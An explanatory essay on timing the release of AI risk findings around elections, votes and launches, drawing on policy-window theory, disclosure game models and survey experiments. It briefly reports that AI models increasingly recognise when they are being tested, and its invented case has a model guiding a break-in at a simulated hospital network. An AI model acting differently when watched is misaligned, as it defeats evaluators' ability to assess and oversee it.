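# Timing the Release of AI Risk Findings around Elections, Votes and Product Launches

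## The findings, the dates and the choices

Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or investigate what those systems have done, sometimes have a result that other people would want before making a decision. Choosing when to publish it is hardest when an election, a legislative vote or an AI product launch is near, because the date can affect who believes the result, who uses it and whom it helps. Central banks, statistical offices and scientific advisers have faced versions of this problem for much longer.

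An invented case shows how close together these dates can fall. A public institute tests a new AI model that its maker has lent it before launch. In seven out of ten attempts, the model guides a person with modest computing skills through a break-in at a simulated hospital network. Two outside reviewers check the work, and the institute's director has the finished report on a Monday. The legislature will vote in ten days on a bill that would make such outside testing compulsory, the maker plans to launch the model in about two weeks, and a general election is three weeks away. The governing party backs the bill, the main opposition party opposes it, and the minister whose department funds the institute is standing for re-election.

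The ready date is the day a finding is complete and checked enough to publish, in this case the Monday. The release date is the day the institute makes the finding public. The decision date is the day of the election, vote or launch that the finding could affect, and the director has three of those to consider. Any time between the ready date and the release date is delay. Everyone else has the time between the release date and the decision date to read, check and answer the report. If the report comes out on the eve of the vote, the maker has no time to reply and legislators have no time to find a mistake.

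### Three kinds of finding

The institute has the results of a safety evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do or tends to do that could cause harm. The model has not yet hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but the results are urgent because they are most useful before launch, while the maker can still add safeguards or hold the model back.

How certain a test result is depends on whether it is worrying or reassuring. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to shape, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that many standard tests don't measure the ability they are meant to, that scores predict real behaviour poorly, and that no tester can foresee every use. They add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A clean result is therefore weak reassurance, while a worrying one at least shows that the model managed the task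 under test conditions. Many findings are less definite. In 2025, for example, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Developers hold most evaluation results, including how their models performed on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this information stays undisclosed. Outsiders often first see it in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, normally at launch.

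An incident report describes harm or unintended behaviour that an AI system has already caused or shown. It gives firmer evidence than an evaluation that the event happened, though often not of its cause, and it is urgent because the same failure may still be hurting people. Lawmakers have therefore set reporting deadlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU AI Act's deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are for telling the authorities, not the public. More people learn of incidents than of test results, because users, police and journalists come across them too. In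 one analysis of generative AI cloud services cited in the paper, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The institute's result would not trigger either reporting deadline. The EU definition of a serious incident requires harm that has already occurred, and California's clause on models that deceive their developers excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes raising the alarm before harm occurs if three conditions are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the risk and its results. The proposal concerns models already in use, but it fits the invented case fairly well, since launch is two weeks away and the maker will not see what happens inside a hospital's network.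 The second condition is harder to judge, because a simulation cannot settle whether severe harm is likely.

An expert risk assessment is a panel's or institute's judgement of how large a risk is, based on many sources. It seldom identifies a flaw that someone could fix this week, so delaying it by a few days usually does less harm than delaying a report of such a flaw. Its broad conclusions rest on more evidence than a single test provides, but developers will have released newer models by the time the panel agrees on the text. The panel and the bodies that commissioned it hold the draft, and they often schedule publication around a meeting. The UN (2026), for instance, released the preliminary report of its 40-member scientific panel on AI on 1 July 2026, five days before governments gathered in Geneva to discuss AI governance.

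### Who controls the decision date

Voters decide an election, and in most countries the law fixes the day, though in some parliamentary systems the head of government can choose it within limits. Legislators decide on a bill, and their leaders can bring the vote forward, postpone it or drop it, so a finding can change the date of a vote on a bill as well as the result. Opponents of the invented bill might ask for a month to study the report, and its supporters might try to vote sooner.

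A launch is different because the company making the decision can also be the publisher of the evidence. It can release its system card on the day of the launch, which leaves customers no time to read it first. It can also respond to other people's plans. If the director tells the maker that her report will appear on the twelfth day, the maker can launch on the eleventh. Companies also have a commercial reason to launch early, since, as Bengio and colleagues observe, a company that waits for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Some companies release a model in stages, starting with a small group, which creates several decision dates instead of one. Evidence that arrives late is still of some use, but repairs after deployment disrupt the work of people who rely on the model.

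### Policy windows

A policy window is a short period in which new evidence can still affect a decision. The idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how federal health care and transport policy formed and set out his theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

Kingdon described three streams that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, people compete to get officials to treat a condition as a problem government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and revise them until they look workable and acceptable, which can take years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, interest-group pressure and the public mood. A window opens when the three come together. Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Those who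 miss one must, in Kingdon's words, “bide their time until the next opportunity comes along” (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the same idea to AI, warning that the chance to set up effective rules may not last.

A finding about risk belongs to the problem stream, and on its own it may achieve little. Attention shifts faster than people can draft policy, so advocates prepare solutions beforehand and wait for a problem that fits. Even dramatic events do not reliably open a window. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research showing that much depends on whether the public already cares, whether the cause is clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. In the invented case, the bill is already written, so the report would arrive with a solution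 at hand, which is why both parties would care so much about its release date.

Later scholars split Kingdon's window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. In the decision window, politicians bargain over whether to adopt the proposal, and vetoes and party numbers matter more. The institute's report would come out during a decision window. A year earlier it might have shaped what the bill required, but now it can do little more than change a few votes.

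The theory explains past events better than it predicts future ones. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work within it, acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the complaint that researchers have not defined or measured its main concepts consistently. Public attention also does not always lead to official attention. Signé cites a study in which social media discussion of AI influenced the agenda of the US Congress when it concerned economics, but not when it concerned ethics. A publisher who aims for a policy window is therefore partly guessing. Cairney and Jones (2016) recall in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that Kingdon compared advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave.

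### Four choices, and the effect of silence

The director can publish the report as soon as it is ready, which is this week. The voters, the legislators and the maker's customers would all have the result in time, and she would have to defend only her standard of readiness. But that standard is a judgement. She could always make a respectable case for one more round of checks, which would delay the report until after the vote without anyone announcing a delay. Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty an “evidence dilemma”, in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

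She can follow a release calendar, a list of publication dates fixed and announced before the results are known. Suppose the institute has promised a report on the first day of each quarter, and the next one falls after the election. Nobody could accuse her of picking the day to suit the contents, but all three decisions would be made without the report. Calendars suit regular figures better than alarming test results, which can come at any time.

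The director can hold the report back until the decision is over. Public bodies have formal versions of this choice. During a quiet period, a set time before a decision, officials do not speak publicly about it. During a pre-election period, long called purdah in Britain, public bodies limit announcements in the weeks before a vote. With three decisions ahead, the director would have to say which one she was waiting for. If she waits only for the legislature, the report comes out just before the launch and the election.

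Or she can publish on the morning of the debate because the report will get the most attention then. This is strategic timing, which means choosing a release date for its effect on a decision or on the publisher's own interests. Delaying the report to spare the minister an awkward week is also strategic timing. A director who adopted a calendar or a quiet period before seeing any results could not have chosen it to suit these findings. Formal models of disclosure deal largely with what an audience can infer from whether the publisher settled the timing before or after seeing the results.

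She cannot keep the institute out of the decision by saying nothing. If she withholds the report, legislators will vote on what is already public, much of which will have come from the maker. Some of them know that the institute has had the model for two months, and they may take its silence to mean that the testers found nothing. Withholding the report therefore helps whichever side benefits from the existing information. Publication also removes the excuse of not knowing. When the scientific panel's report came out, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said, “We can no longer say we did not know” (UN, 2026).

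### Why a coincidence of dates does not prove intent

If the director publishes on the Monday, the opposition will probably say she timed the report to help the government. Her critics can see the release date and the decision date, but they usually cannot see when the report was ready, and without that date they cannot tell a prompt release from a calculated one.

Many releases fall shortly before a major decision by chance. Suppose a country has three major decision dates in a year, well spread out, and people find any release in the three weeks before one of them suspicious. Those weeks cover 63 days, so about one release in six would look suspicious even if publishers chose their dates at random. With eight such decisions, the share rises to nearly half. Findings can also come out near a product launch for an innocent reason. A developer lends out a model for testing because its launch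 is near, so the results tend to be ready around the same time.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make a similar point about accusations against regulators. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrel days before the father was murdered, the police would have reason to investigate the son, but no grounds to convict him. Better evidence about timing would be a dated record of when the reviewers finished, or a long run of releases in which the publisher handled reassuring and alarming results alike.

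### Credibility and capture

Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a finding and the body that publishes it. People can accept a result but decide that its publisher is playing politics, and then doubt the next result. Credibility also varies with the audience. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both the Democratic and the Republican side. An institute that publishes before the election could gain trust on one side and lose it on the other.

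Regulatory capture means bending rules, or the evidence behind them, to serve an interested party. Carpenter and Moss, quoted in The Regulatory Review, limit the term to regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest “by the intent and action of the industry itself”. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), uses a broader definition that includes capture by any special interest. The broader definition suits questions of timing better because it covers more than industry. A company can bury a bad result in a launch-day document, a government can keep its own institute quiet until the polls close, and a campaign group can save a finding for the day it will most damage an opponent.

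Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produces an outcome against the public interest. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence the companies had. Wei and colleagues also warn that some accusations of capture serve the accuser's own interests. One form of capture they describe is "information capture", in which companies shape what policymakers know. Choosing when to release findings is one way to do this.

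Evidence of information capture is mixed so far. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government dockets about AI and found that, for comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments, but it doesn't settle whether they influence regulators through private meetings or by withholding results.

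### Delay that protects the public and delay that protects the holder

Some delays are plainly right. If the institute's test exposed a flaw in software that real hospitals use, immediate publication could give attackers a method before a repair existed. Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw, then tell the public after a delay of agreed length. During that delay, somebody is working on the repair and people outside the organisation holding the finding know about the problem.

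A delay that protects the holder often comes with the same explanation. Suppose the maker asks the director for four weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The request may be sincere, but it would also delay the report until after the vote, the launch and the election. The director could ask whether the maker will postpone the launch for the same four weeks. If it won't, customers will be using the unrepaired model before the public hears about the flaw, and the delay will mainly protect the maker. She could also ask which parts of the report need to be withheld for safety. Safety is a good reason to keep the steps of the break-in private until the repair is done, but a much weaker reason to keep legislators from learning that the break-in worked, unless that fact alone would lead attackers to the flaw.

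## What formal models say about releasing information before a deadline

People who cannot see when a finding was ready must guess from its release date, or from silence. Since around 1980 economists have studied this guessing with simple games between a sender, who may hold information, and a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. They look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by acting differently. In these games the sender is self-interested and the receiver draws every inference the evidence allows, though real legislators and voters probably infer less.

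### Silence as bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman reached a similar conclusion that year. Suppose a developer has tested its new model for safety and given it a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. It can publish the true score or keep quiet, but it cannot publish a false one. If customers assume that developers with scores below 50 keep quiet, they will estimate a silent developer's score at 25, the average for that group. A developer with a score of 40 then does better to publish. Once everyone above 25 publishes, customers lower their estimate for the silent ones to 12.5, and more developers publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when all but the very worst have published.

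Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, write the stopping point as an equation. If developers publish only scores above a cut-off x, then x must equal the average of all scores at or below x. Only the lowest possible score satisfies this equation.

The argument holds only if customers know that the developer has a score and which result it would prefer. In the invented case, the maker wants its model to look safe, so if it keeps quiet about its own tests, a reader should suspect a bad result. The institute belongs to a government that wants the bill to pass, and an alarming result would help the bill. Legislators should therefore take the director's silence as a sign that the model did well if they think she shares the government's aim, but as a sign that it did badly if they think she is protecting the maker.

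In practice, firms withhold a great deal. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting later earnings. He argued that shareholders often do not know whether a manager has a forecast, so a firm with a poor forecast can pass for a firm with none.

A sender can hide less when the audience has a better idea of who has run a test. If there is a 50% chance that the developer in the example has a score, the cut-off below which developers keep quiet is about 41. It falls to about 24 if the chance is 90%, and to about 9 if it is 99%. Announcing that the institute has received a model for testing would therefore make an unwelcome result harder to hide, even if the announcement included nothing about the result.

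Outside news also affects when to release a finding. Acharya and colleagues add a public announcement about market conditions, due on a known date. A firm that discloses beforehand gives up the chance that good news will lift its share price further than its own disclosure would, so firms hold back their results as the date approaches. Bad news sets off a burst of disclosures, because the results firms had been hiding now look better than investors expect. By the same reasoning, a developer with a mediocre safety result might publish it just after a rival's accident.

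A sender can influence a receiver without permanently hiding anything. In *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (2025), a sender who can make only true statements moves the receiver's belief in its favour by releasing good news quickly and bad news slowly.

### Credibility against scrutiny

In the games of Milgrom and Dye, the receiver can trust a published result immediately. Findings about AI risk can seldom be trusted that quickly, since outsiders might need weeks to repeat the institute's break-in. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models claims that people can check only gradually as a decision date approaches. Its main example is a scandal before a US presidential election.

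The sender is an opposition group that wants a candidate to lose, and the receiver is the median voter. The candidate is either fit or unfit for office. The group may obtain damaging material at a random time, the ready date, and only the group knows whether and when it has. It also knows whether scrutiny would tend to support the accusation. Gratton and colleagues call a sender "good" if its accusation is sound and "bad" if it isn't, whatever its motives. The group can release the material immediately, later or never. After release, journalists, opponents and officials start testing the claim. The sender cares only about how strongly the voter believes the accusation on election day, the decision date.

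Early release allows more scrutiny, which a good sender welcomes because checking tends to strengthen a sound claim, but a bad sender risks exposure with every extra day. In 2004, for example, CBS broadcast documents about George W. Bush's military service on 8 September and reported on 20 September that its source had lied, which left voters six weeks to absorb the correction before the election. Gratton and colleagues argue in a 2016 draft that the source did not wait until just before the election because voters would have seriously doubted documents that appeared so late.

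In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues consider most plausible, good senders release as soon as they can, while bad senders release later or never. Voters trust a claim a little less the later it is released. For a bad sender, this loss of credibility exactly cancels the benefit of a shorter period of scrutiny, so it does equally well releasing late or staying silent. Other patterns would give bad senders a reason to change their timing. If good and bad senders released at the same times, voters could learn nothing from the date, and a bad sender would do better to wait and avoid scrutiny. If only good senders released on some date, voters would fully believe any claim made that day, and bad senders would join in unless the risk of exposure was too great.

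### A worked example

Gratton and colleagues plot a case with an arrival rate of 1, a debunking rate of 2, a prior belief of 0.5 and a deadline of 1. If the deadline is day 100 of a campaign, material has a 63% chance of reaching the sender by election day, and a false accusation takes an average of 50 days to debunk once it is public. Voters initially think the candidate is equally likely to be fit or unfit. In this version, scrutiny can refute a false accusation but can never prove a true one.

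Write α for the arrival rate, λ for the debunking rate, π for the prior belief and T for the deadline. Provided the prior is above a cut-off, which is about 0.18 here, the voter's belief on election day if nothing has come out is

µ(T) = (1 + A)^(−λ/(α + λ)), where A = exp(αT) × (α + λ)(1 − π)/(λπ).

With these values A is about 4.08 and µ(T) is about 0.34. Bad senders begin releasing at

t̄ = T − (1/λ) × ln(1/µ(T)),

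which is about 0.46, or day 46. From then on, the belief that voters attach to a claim released at time t, before anyone has checked it, is

µ(t) = µ(T) / (1 − µ(T) × (exp(λ(T − t)) − 1)).

| Release day | Belief on release | Chance that a false claim survives to election day | Final belief if nobody refutes it | Average final belief for a bad sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
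| 60 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Never | – | – | – | 0.34 |

A bad sender who released on day 20 would be fully trusted at first but would have only a one in five chance of reaching election day unexposed. It does better by waiting, and all dates after day 46 are equally good for it. A good sender is never refuted, so it receives the full final belief, which would fall from 0.75 to 0.50 if it waited from day 60 to day 80.

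By election day, bad senders have released with a probability of about 0.28, compared with 0.63 for good senders. About two in three claims released in the last hours are false. The rest come from good senders whose material arrived late, and voters cannot tell them from the false ones. A late release still helps the accuser somewhat. On day 80 it raises voters' belief from 0.34 to 0.41, because the earlier silence had already lowered it well below its starting level of 0.5.

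Faster checking deters bad senders. If the debunking rate doubles to 4, they wait until about day 70 and release with a probability of only 0.16.

### Scandals and share offerings

To test the prediction that false claims come later, Gratton and colleagues used the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's data on US presidential scandals from 1977 to 2008. They took the first terms of five presidents who ran for re-election and dated each scandal by its first mention in the Washington Post. They then searched later press coverage, court decisions and books, and coded a scandal as real if this evidence confirmed damaging conduct by the president, close family or political associates. They coded it as fake if a libel case succeeded or if everyone involved had been cleared. Holden (2020), in *Vital Signs*, names two of the fake scandals: the "Billygate" claims of October 1980 that Jimmy Carter's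 brother was a Libyan agent of influence, and the 1996 "Filegate" claims that the Clinton White House had improperly obtained FBI files on opponents.

Most of the fake scandals broke in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were scattered across the whole term. That fits the model better than the idea that accusers simply wait until voters are paying attention, because then real scandals would come late too. But there were only 15 scandals. When Gratton and colleagues tested whether the fake ones came later, they got a p-value of 0.114, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 11% of the time. Researchers usually ask for 5% or less. For the 10 scandals in the last 60 weeks, the p-value was 0.003, which is much stronger evidence, but it depends on very few events and on the researchers' choice of when a campaign begins. Some of the scandals counted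 as fake may also have been real but never proven.

Share offerings provided a larger sample. A company going public announces its offering before the first day of trading, and investors use the gap to study the company's prospects. If the model is right, weaker companies should choose shorter gaps. Gratton and colleagues looked at US offerings from 1983 to 2016 and classed a company as good if its shares later beat the market, measured over three years (529 observations) and over five years (403 observations).

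In both samples, good and bad companies chose different gaps. Under the model, the ratio of bad companies to good ones should also rise steadily as the gap gets shorter. The five-year data are consistent with this pattern (p = 0.361), but the three-year data are not (p < 0.001). Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether weak companies choose short gaps to escape scrutiny or just need money at shorter notice. The evidence for the model is therefore moderate for share offerings and thin for elections, and none of it concerns scientific findings.

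### Would a compulsory silence help?

One response to late accusations is to ban them. More than a third of the world's countries forbid campaigning for a day or more before an election, and Gratton and colleagues suggest that their model could help to evaluate such laws. Under their equilibrium conditions, a ban in the worked example leaves voters no better informed. If nobody may release an accusation after day 80, although people may go on checking earlier ones, the probability that a bad sender releases one falls by half, from 0.28 to 0.14. For good senders it falls from 0.63 to 0.55, because some sound material arrives too late. When the candidate really is unfit, the probability that voters assign to this on election day averages 0.658 with the ban and 0.661 without it. Voters gain little from the ban because they already discount late claims, but voters who take such claims at face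 value would gain more.

Telegin (2023), in *Always Silent?*, asks the related question of whether a central bank should always keep to its quiet period before an interest-rate decision. In Telegin's model, unexpected economic news arrives just after the quiet period begins, and the bank's analysts work out how the bank would normally respond. The bank can publish their assessment or say nothing until its board announces the decision. The board may depart from the analysts' view, and the bank knows better than investors how likely that is but cannot tell them.

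The bank wants to avoid jumps in share prices, both when it speaks and when the decision comes out. It also wants investors to be exactly as certain about the decision as the facts justify. Investors will learn the contents of the analysts' assessment on decision day anyway, so staying silent only delays the shock.

Telegin found no exact solution, so he simulated the model under many combinations of assumptions. A bank that decided case by case whether to speak usually did better than one that never spoke. It still did better on average when it minded price jumps in the quiet period twice as much as jumps on decision day. A bank that always spoke also did better than one that never did, unless it cared far more about jumps in the quiet period than on decision day. The case for speaking was strongest when investors were unsure how the bank would react to the news and the board mostly agreed.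 If the bank spoke nearly every time, investors took a rare silence to mean that the board was divided.

Telegin did not fit the assumptions to any real bank's behaviour, so the simulations show that an unconditional quiet period can be a mistake, but not how often. The model also leaves out the harm of being accused of taking sides, which is the main reason for a public institute to keep quiet before an election. Still, the director in the invented case could adapt Telegin's proposal to publish what the analysts know but not what the board will decide. She could publish her test results and decline to comment on the bill.

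### How well the models fit findings about AI

The director cannot be sure that her result will hold up, whereas a campaign may know that its document is forged. Gratton and colleagues show that their conclusions still hold when the sender is unsure of the truth, as James Comey, then head of the FBI, was when he reopened the inquiry into Hillary Clinton's emails before the 2016 election. The most confident senders release at once, and the others wait longer the less confident they are.

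However, the sender in this model learns nothing by waiting. An institute that waits is often running more checks and learning more from them. Legislators who reasoned like the model's voters would mistake a careful institute for one with a weak finding.

The worked example also assumes fairly quick debunking, but in the invented case only the maker and the institute have the unreleased model, so hardly anyone else could repeat the test before the vote. If the debunking rate is 0.5 instead of 2, a false claim takes 200 days on average to be debunked, twice the length of the campaign. Bad senders then release from the first day, with a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.63 for good senders. Belief on release falls only from 0.64 on the first day to 0.45 on the last, so the release date is weak evidence of a finding's quality when nobody can check the finding quickly.

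Reassuring findings fit the example better than alarming ones. If a developer claims that its model cannot help with a certain kind of attack, one successful attempt refutes the claim, but no number of failed attempts proves it. By contrast, anyone with access to the model could confirm the break-in the institute claims by repeating it, while a failed attempt would prove little.

Some senders care more about the policy than about their reputation. The opposition group in Gratton and colleagues' model is one example, since it does not care what anyone thinks of it after election day. An institute that must publish again next year has more to lose from a false alarm, which should make it less willing to release a weak finding, whatever the date.

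*Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) extends the policy motive by letting the sender fabricate evidence. A decision-maker is waiting for proof that would justify a risky choice and will eventually give up and choose the safe one. The sender would make the same choice as the decision-maker if the facts were known, but loses more from playing safe and so prefers the risky option while there is doubt. Early on, even a sender who can cheat does not, because real evidence may still arrive and is valuable to both sides. After what Boleslavsky calls the soft deadline, the sender may fabricate evidence at any moment, fearing that the decision-maker is about to give up. The decision-maker may also give up at any moment, because new evidence has become less trustworthy. The more the decision-maker suspects dishonesty at the outset, the earlier this phase begins. If the suspicion is strong enough,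 waiting for evidence is worthless from the start.

This sender does not want a bad outcome. The closest counterpart in AI policy might be an advocate who believes that a model is dangerous and fears that a bill will fail before there is proof. The advocate would be most tempted to overstate a preliminary result in the last days before the vote.

A vote also has a threshold, so support beyond a majority may be worth nothing to the bill's backers. Gratton and colleagues find that the pattern can weaken in such cases. If the receiver is already convinced enough to act as the sender wishes, their model has an equilibrium in which nobody releases anything before the deadline. A government with a safe majority for its bill gains little from another alarming report and might prefer to avoid the scrutiny it would bring.

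The results hold even if the sender is unsure when the deadline will fall, as when a vote is delayed for unrelated reasons. But they do not cover a company that launches its product early because it has heard that a report is coming.

Finally, when a release date is customary, receivers may learn nothing about the sender from it. Gratton and colleagues prove that for any set of dates there is an equilibrium in which good senders release only on those dates. Since developers normally publish system cards at launch, customers have little reason to think worse of a developer that does the same. Gratton and colleagues exclude these equilibria by assuming that receivers would attribute an unexpected early release to a good sender, because good senders gain the most from releasing early. Under that assumption, a developer confident in its tests could stand out by publishing the results weeks before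 launch.

### If the ready date is public

Six days before Russia's 2012 presidential election, the state television station Channel One reported a plot to kill Vladimir Putin. It said it had received the information ten days earlier, a detail few publishers disclose, but did not explain the wait. According to the 2016 draft by Gratton and colleagues, commentators doubted the story partly because of its timing.

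Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study how verifiable dates on evidence affect when it is released. In their model, which has no deadline, a sender obtains one result about something that changes over time and wants to look good at every moment. If the audience can verify the date, the sender publishes a favourable result at once, because waiting cannot make it look newer, and holds back an unfavourable one until it is too old to harm the audience's current opinion. Without dates, a patient sender with a good reputation may stockpile favourable results and later present them as new, and an unfavourable result may stay hidden for a very long time. AI test results also go out of date, because developers keep updating their models, and a developer could present a clean result from an old version as if it described the one on sale.

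The effect of a public ready date before a deadline is an inference from adding Kolb and Zhou's idea to Gratton and colleagues' model, because Kolb and Zhou do not model an election or a vote. Suppose every release in the worked example carries a ready date that nobody can forge. Good senders still release at once, so any gap between the ready date and the release date reveals a bad sender. Bad senders can therefore no longer save material for the final weeks and must release it on the day it arrives or never. The probability that they release falls from 0.28 to about 0.23.

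Good senders benefit more from dates when their material arrives late. Without dates, voters' belief in a claim released on the last day is only 0.34. With dates, their belief when a claim is released is always at least 0.5, because sound and unsound material are equally likely to arrive on any given day and bad senders have no stockpiled material to release.

The institute's outside reviewers could go further by announcing the day they finished, without revealing the result. People would then know if a finished report had not been published, which would remove the reason silence can succeed in Dye's model and restore the pressure to publish that Milgrom described.

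Both inferences assume that a sender with a sound finding has no honest reason to wait. But the director may have one if the hospitals need time to repair a flaw. The register would have to record the reason for the delay and its agreed length. Otherwise, legislators would treat a delay that protects patients as a sign of a weak finding. A director who decides when a report is ready could also postpone the ready date by ordering more checks, which is harder if the outside reviewers keep the log.

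## Experiments and natural experiments on timing, trust and votes

In the models of disclosure, people are assumed to judge a claim partly by when it appears. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with survey experiments and natural experiments. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to read different versions of a message and compare their answers. In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control, such as a lottery or a logistical breakdown, divides people or towns into groups that are similar enough to compare.

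### A vaccine approved a week before or after an election

The most direct test is *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures* (Bokemper, Huber and colleagues, 2021), which asked Americans in 2020, before any vaccine was available, how they would respond to an approval announced one week before or one week after the presidential election. The pre-election announcement considerably reduced people's belief that the vaccine was safe and effective, and fewer of them intended to take it. A University of Washington summary (2021) gives the fall in intended vaccination as 14%, which could mean 14 percentage points or a smaller, relative drop of 14%.

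Two extra weeks of testing would hardly explain such a gap. It seems more likely that people suspected politicians of hurrying the regulator. President Trump had said publicly that a vaccine might be ready by election day. An approval before the vote would have helped him, but one a week after it would have come too late to win him support. The experiment therefore changed both the date of the approval and who stood to gain from it. These also change together in real elections, but the result doesn't show whether people would distrust a release close to a vote if nobody obviously benefited from it.

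According to the University of Washington summary, people who already had high confidence in vaccines were especially sensitive to the political context. An institute therefore can't assume that its natural supporters will overlook a suspiciously timed release.

Who endorsed the vaccine also mattered. Bokemper and colleagues found that an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised confidence in the vaccine. In Medical Xpress' *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* (2020), one of the researchers concluded that vaccine messages work best when they come from experts rather than politicians. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments from October 2020. Without any endorsement, about two-thirds of Americans intended to be vaccinated. An endorsement by Trump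 lowered that share by about 9 percentage points, while one by Fauci raised it by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled the negative effect of Trump's.

In the invented case, an alarming report would help the governing party's bill, much as an early approval would have helped Trump. These results suggest that the institute's researchers should present the report and that the minister standing for re-election should stay away. The comparison is loose, though, because a vaccine approval is reassuring news that people act on by getting vaccinated, while the break-in test is alarming news that few voters would have to act on personally.

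### An endorsement and trust in a journal

In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how this affected the journal's credibility. In the summer of 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, including the journal's criticism of Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Trump.

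Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 20th percentile. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11. In a population split evenly between the two groups, average trust would fall by about 0.37.

The loss of trust also changed what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, as the Delta variant was spreading across the United States. In the comparison group, 37.1% of Trump supporters asked for the article from *Nature*, and the endorsement cut this by 14.2 percentage points. Yet Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed opinions of Biden or Trump.

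Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations depending on the question. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that it extended to scientists generally. It checks Zhang's analysis but does not show how new participants would react.

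Separate samples provide some support for the wider effect. *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, published in The Conversation, describes an experiment in which some people read about a scientific publication and others also read what it had said about Biden and Trump. Those who saw the political statement trusted science slightly less, both in a first sample of 2,975 Americans and in a second of 1,000. The difference was largest among conservatives. Zhang lists as an open question whether criticism without an endorsement would have the same effect. This experiment doesn't answer it, because some of the publications had only criticised Trump while others had endorsed Biden, and the reported results combine the two.

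Zhang's experiment took place about nine months after the election, so it measured the effect of taking sides, not of timing. He questioned participants only once, so the experiment doesn't show how long the distrust lasts.

### How much advocacy costs credibility

Scientists can take public positions ranging from reporting a result to endorsing a candidate. The climate scientist Simon Donner has arranged these positions on a scale, which Zhang uses to explain why studies have produced different results. Scientists run a greater risk of alienating people with different politics when their statements depend more on personal values and call for more specific action.

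An experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, published in 2017, suggested that scientists could go quite far along this scale. The team ran it in the summer of 2014, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson lost no credibility by discussing policy options, urging people to act or even making one specific recommendation. Of the six posts tested, only a call to build nuclear power plants made people trust him less. Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned that scientists should not take them as “a green light”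 to speak without thinking about the consequences.

Later work gives more reason for caution. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which Americans rated two environmental scientists, only one of whom was an activist. In the 2024 experiment (491 participants), the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and interviews. In the 2025 experiment (636 participants), police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway, while the other scientist taught and did research.

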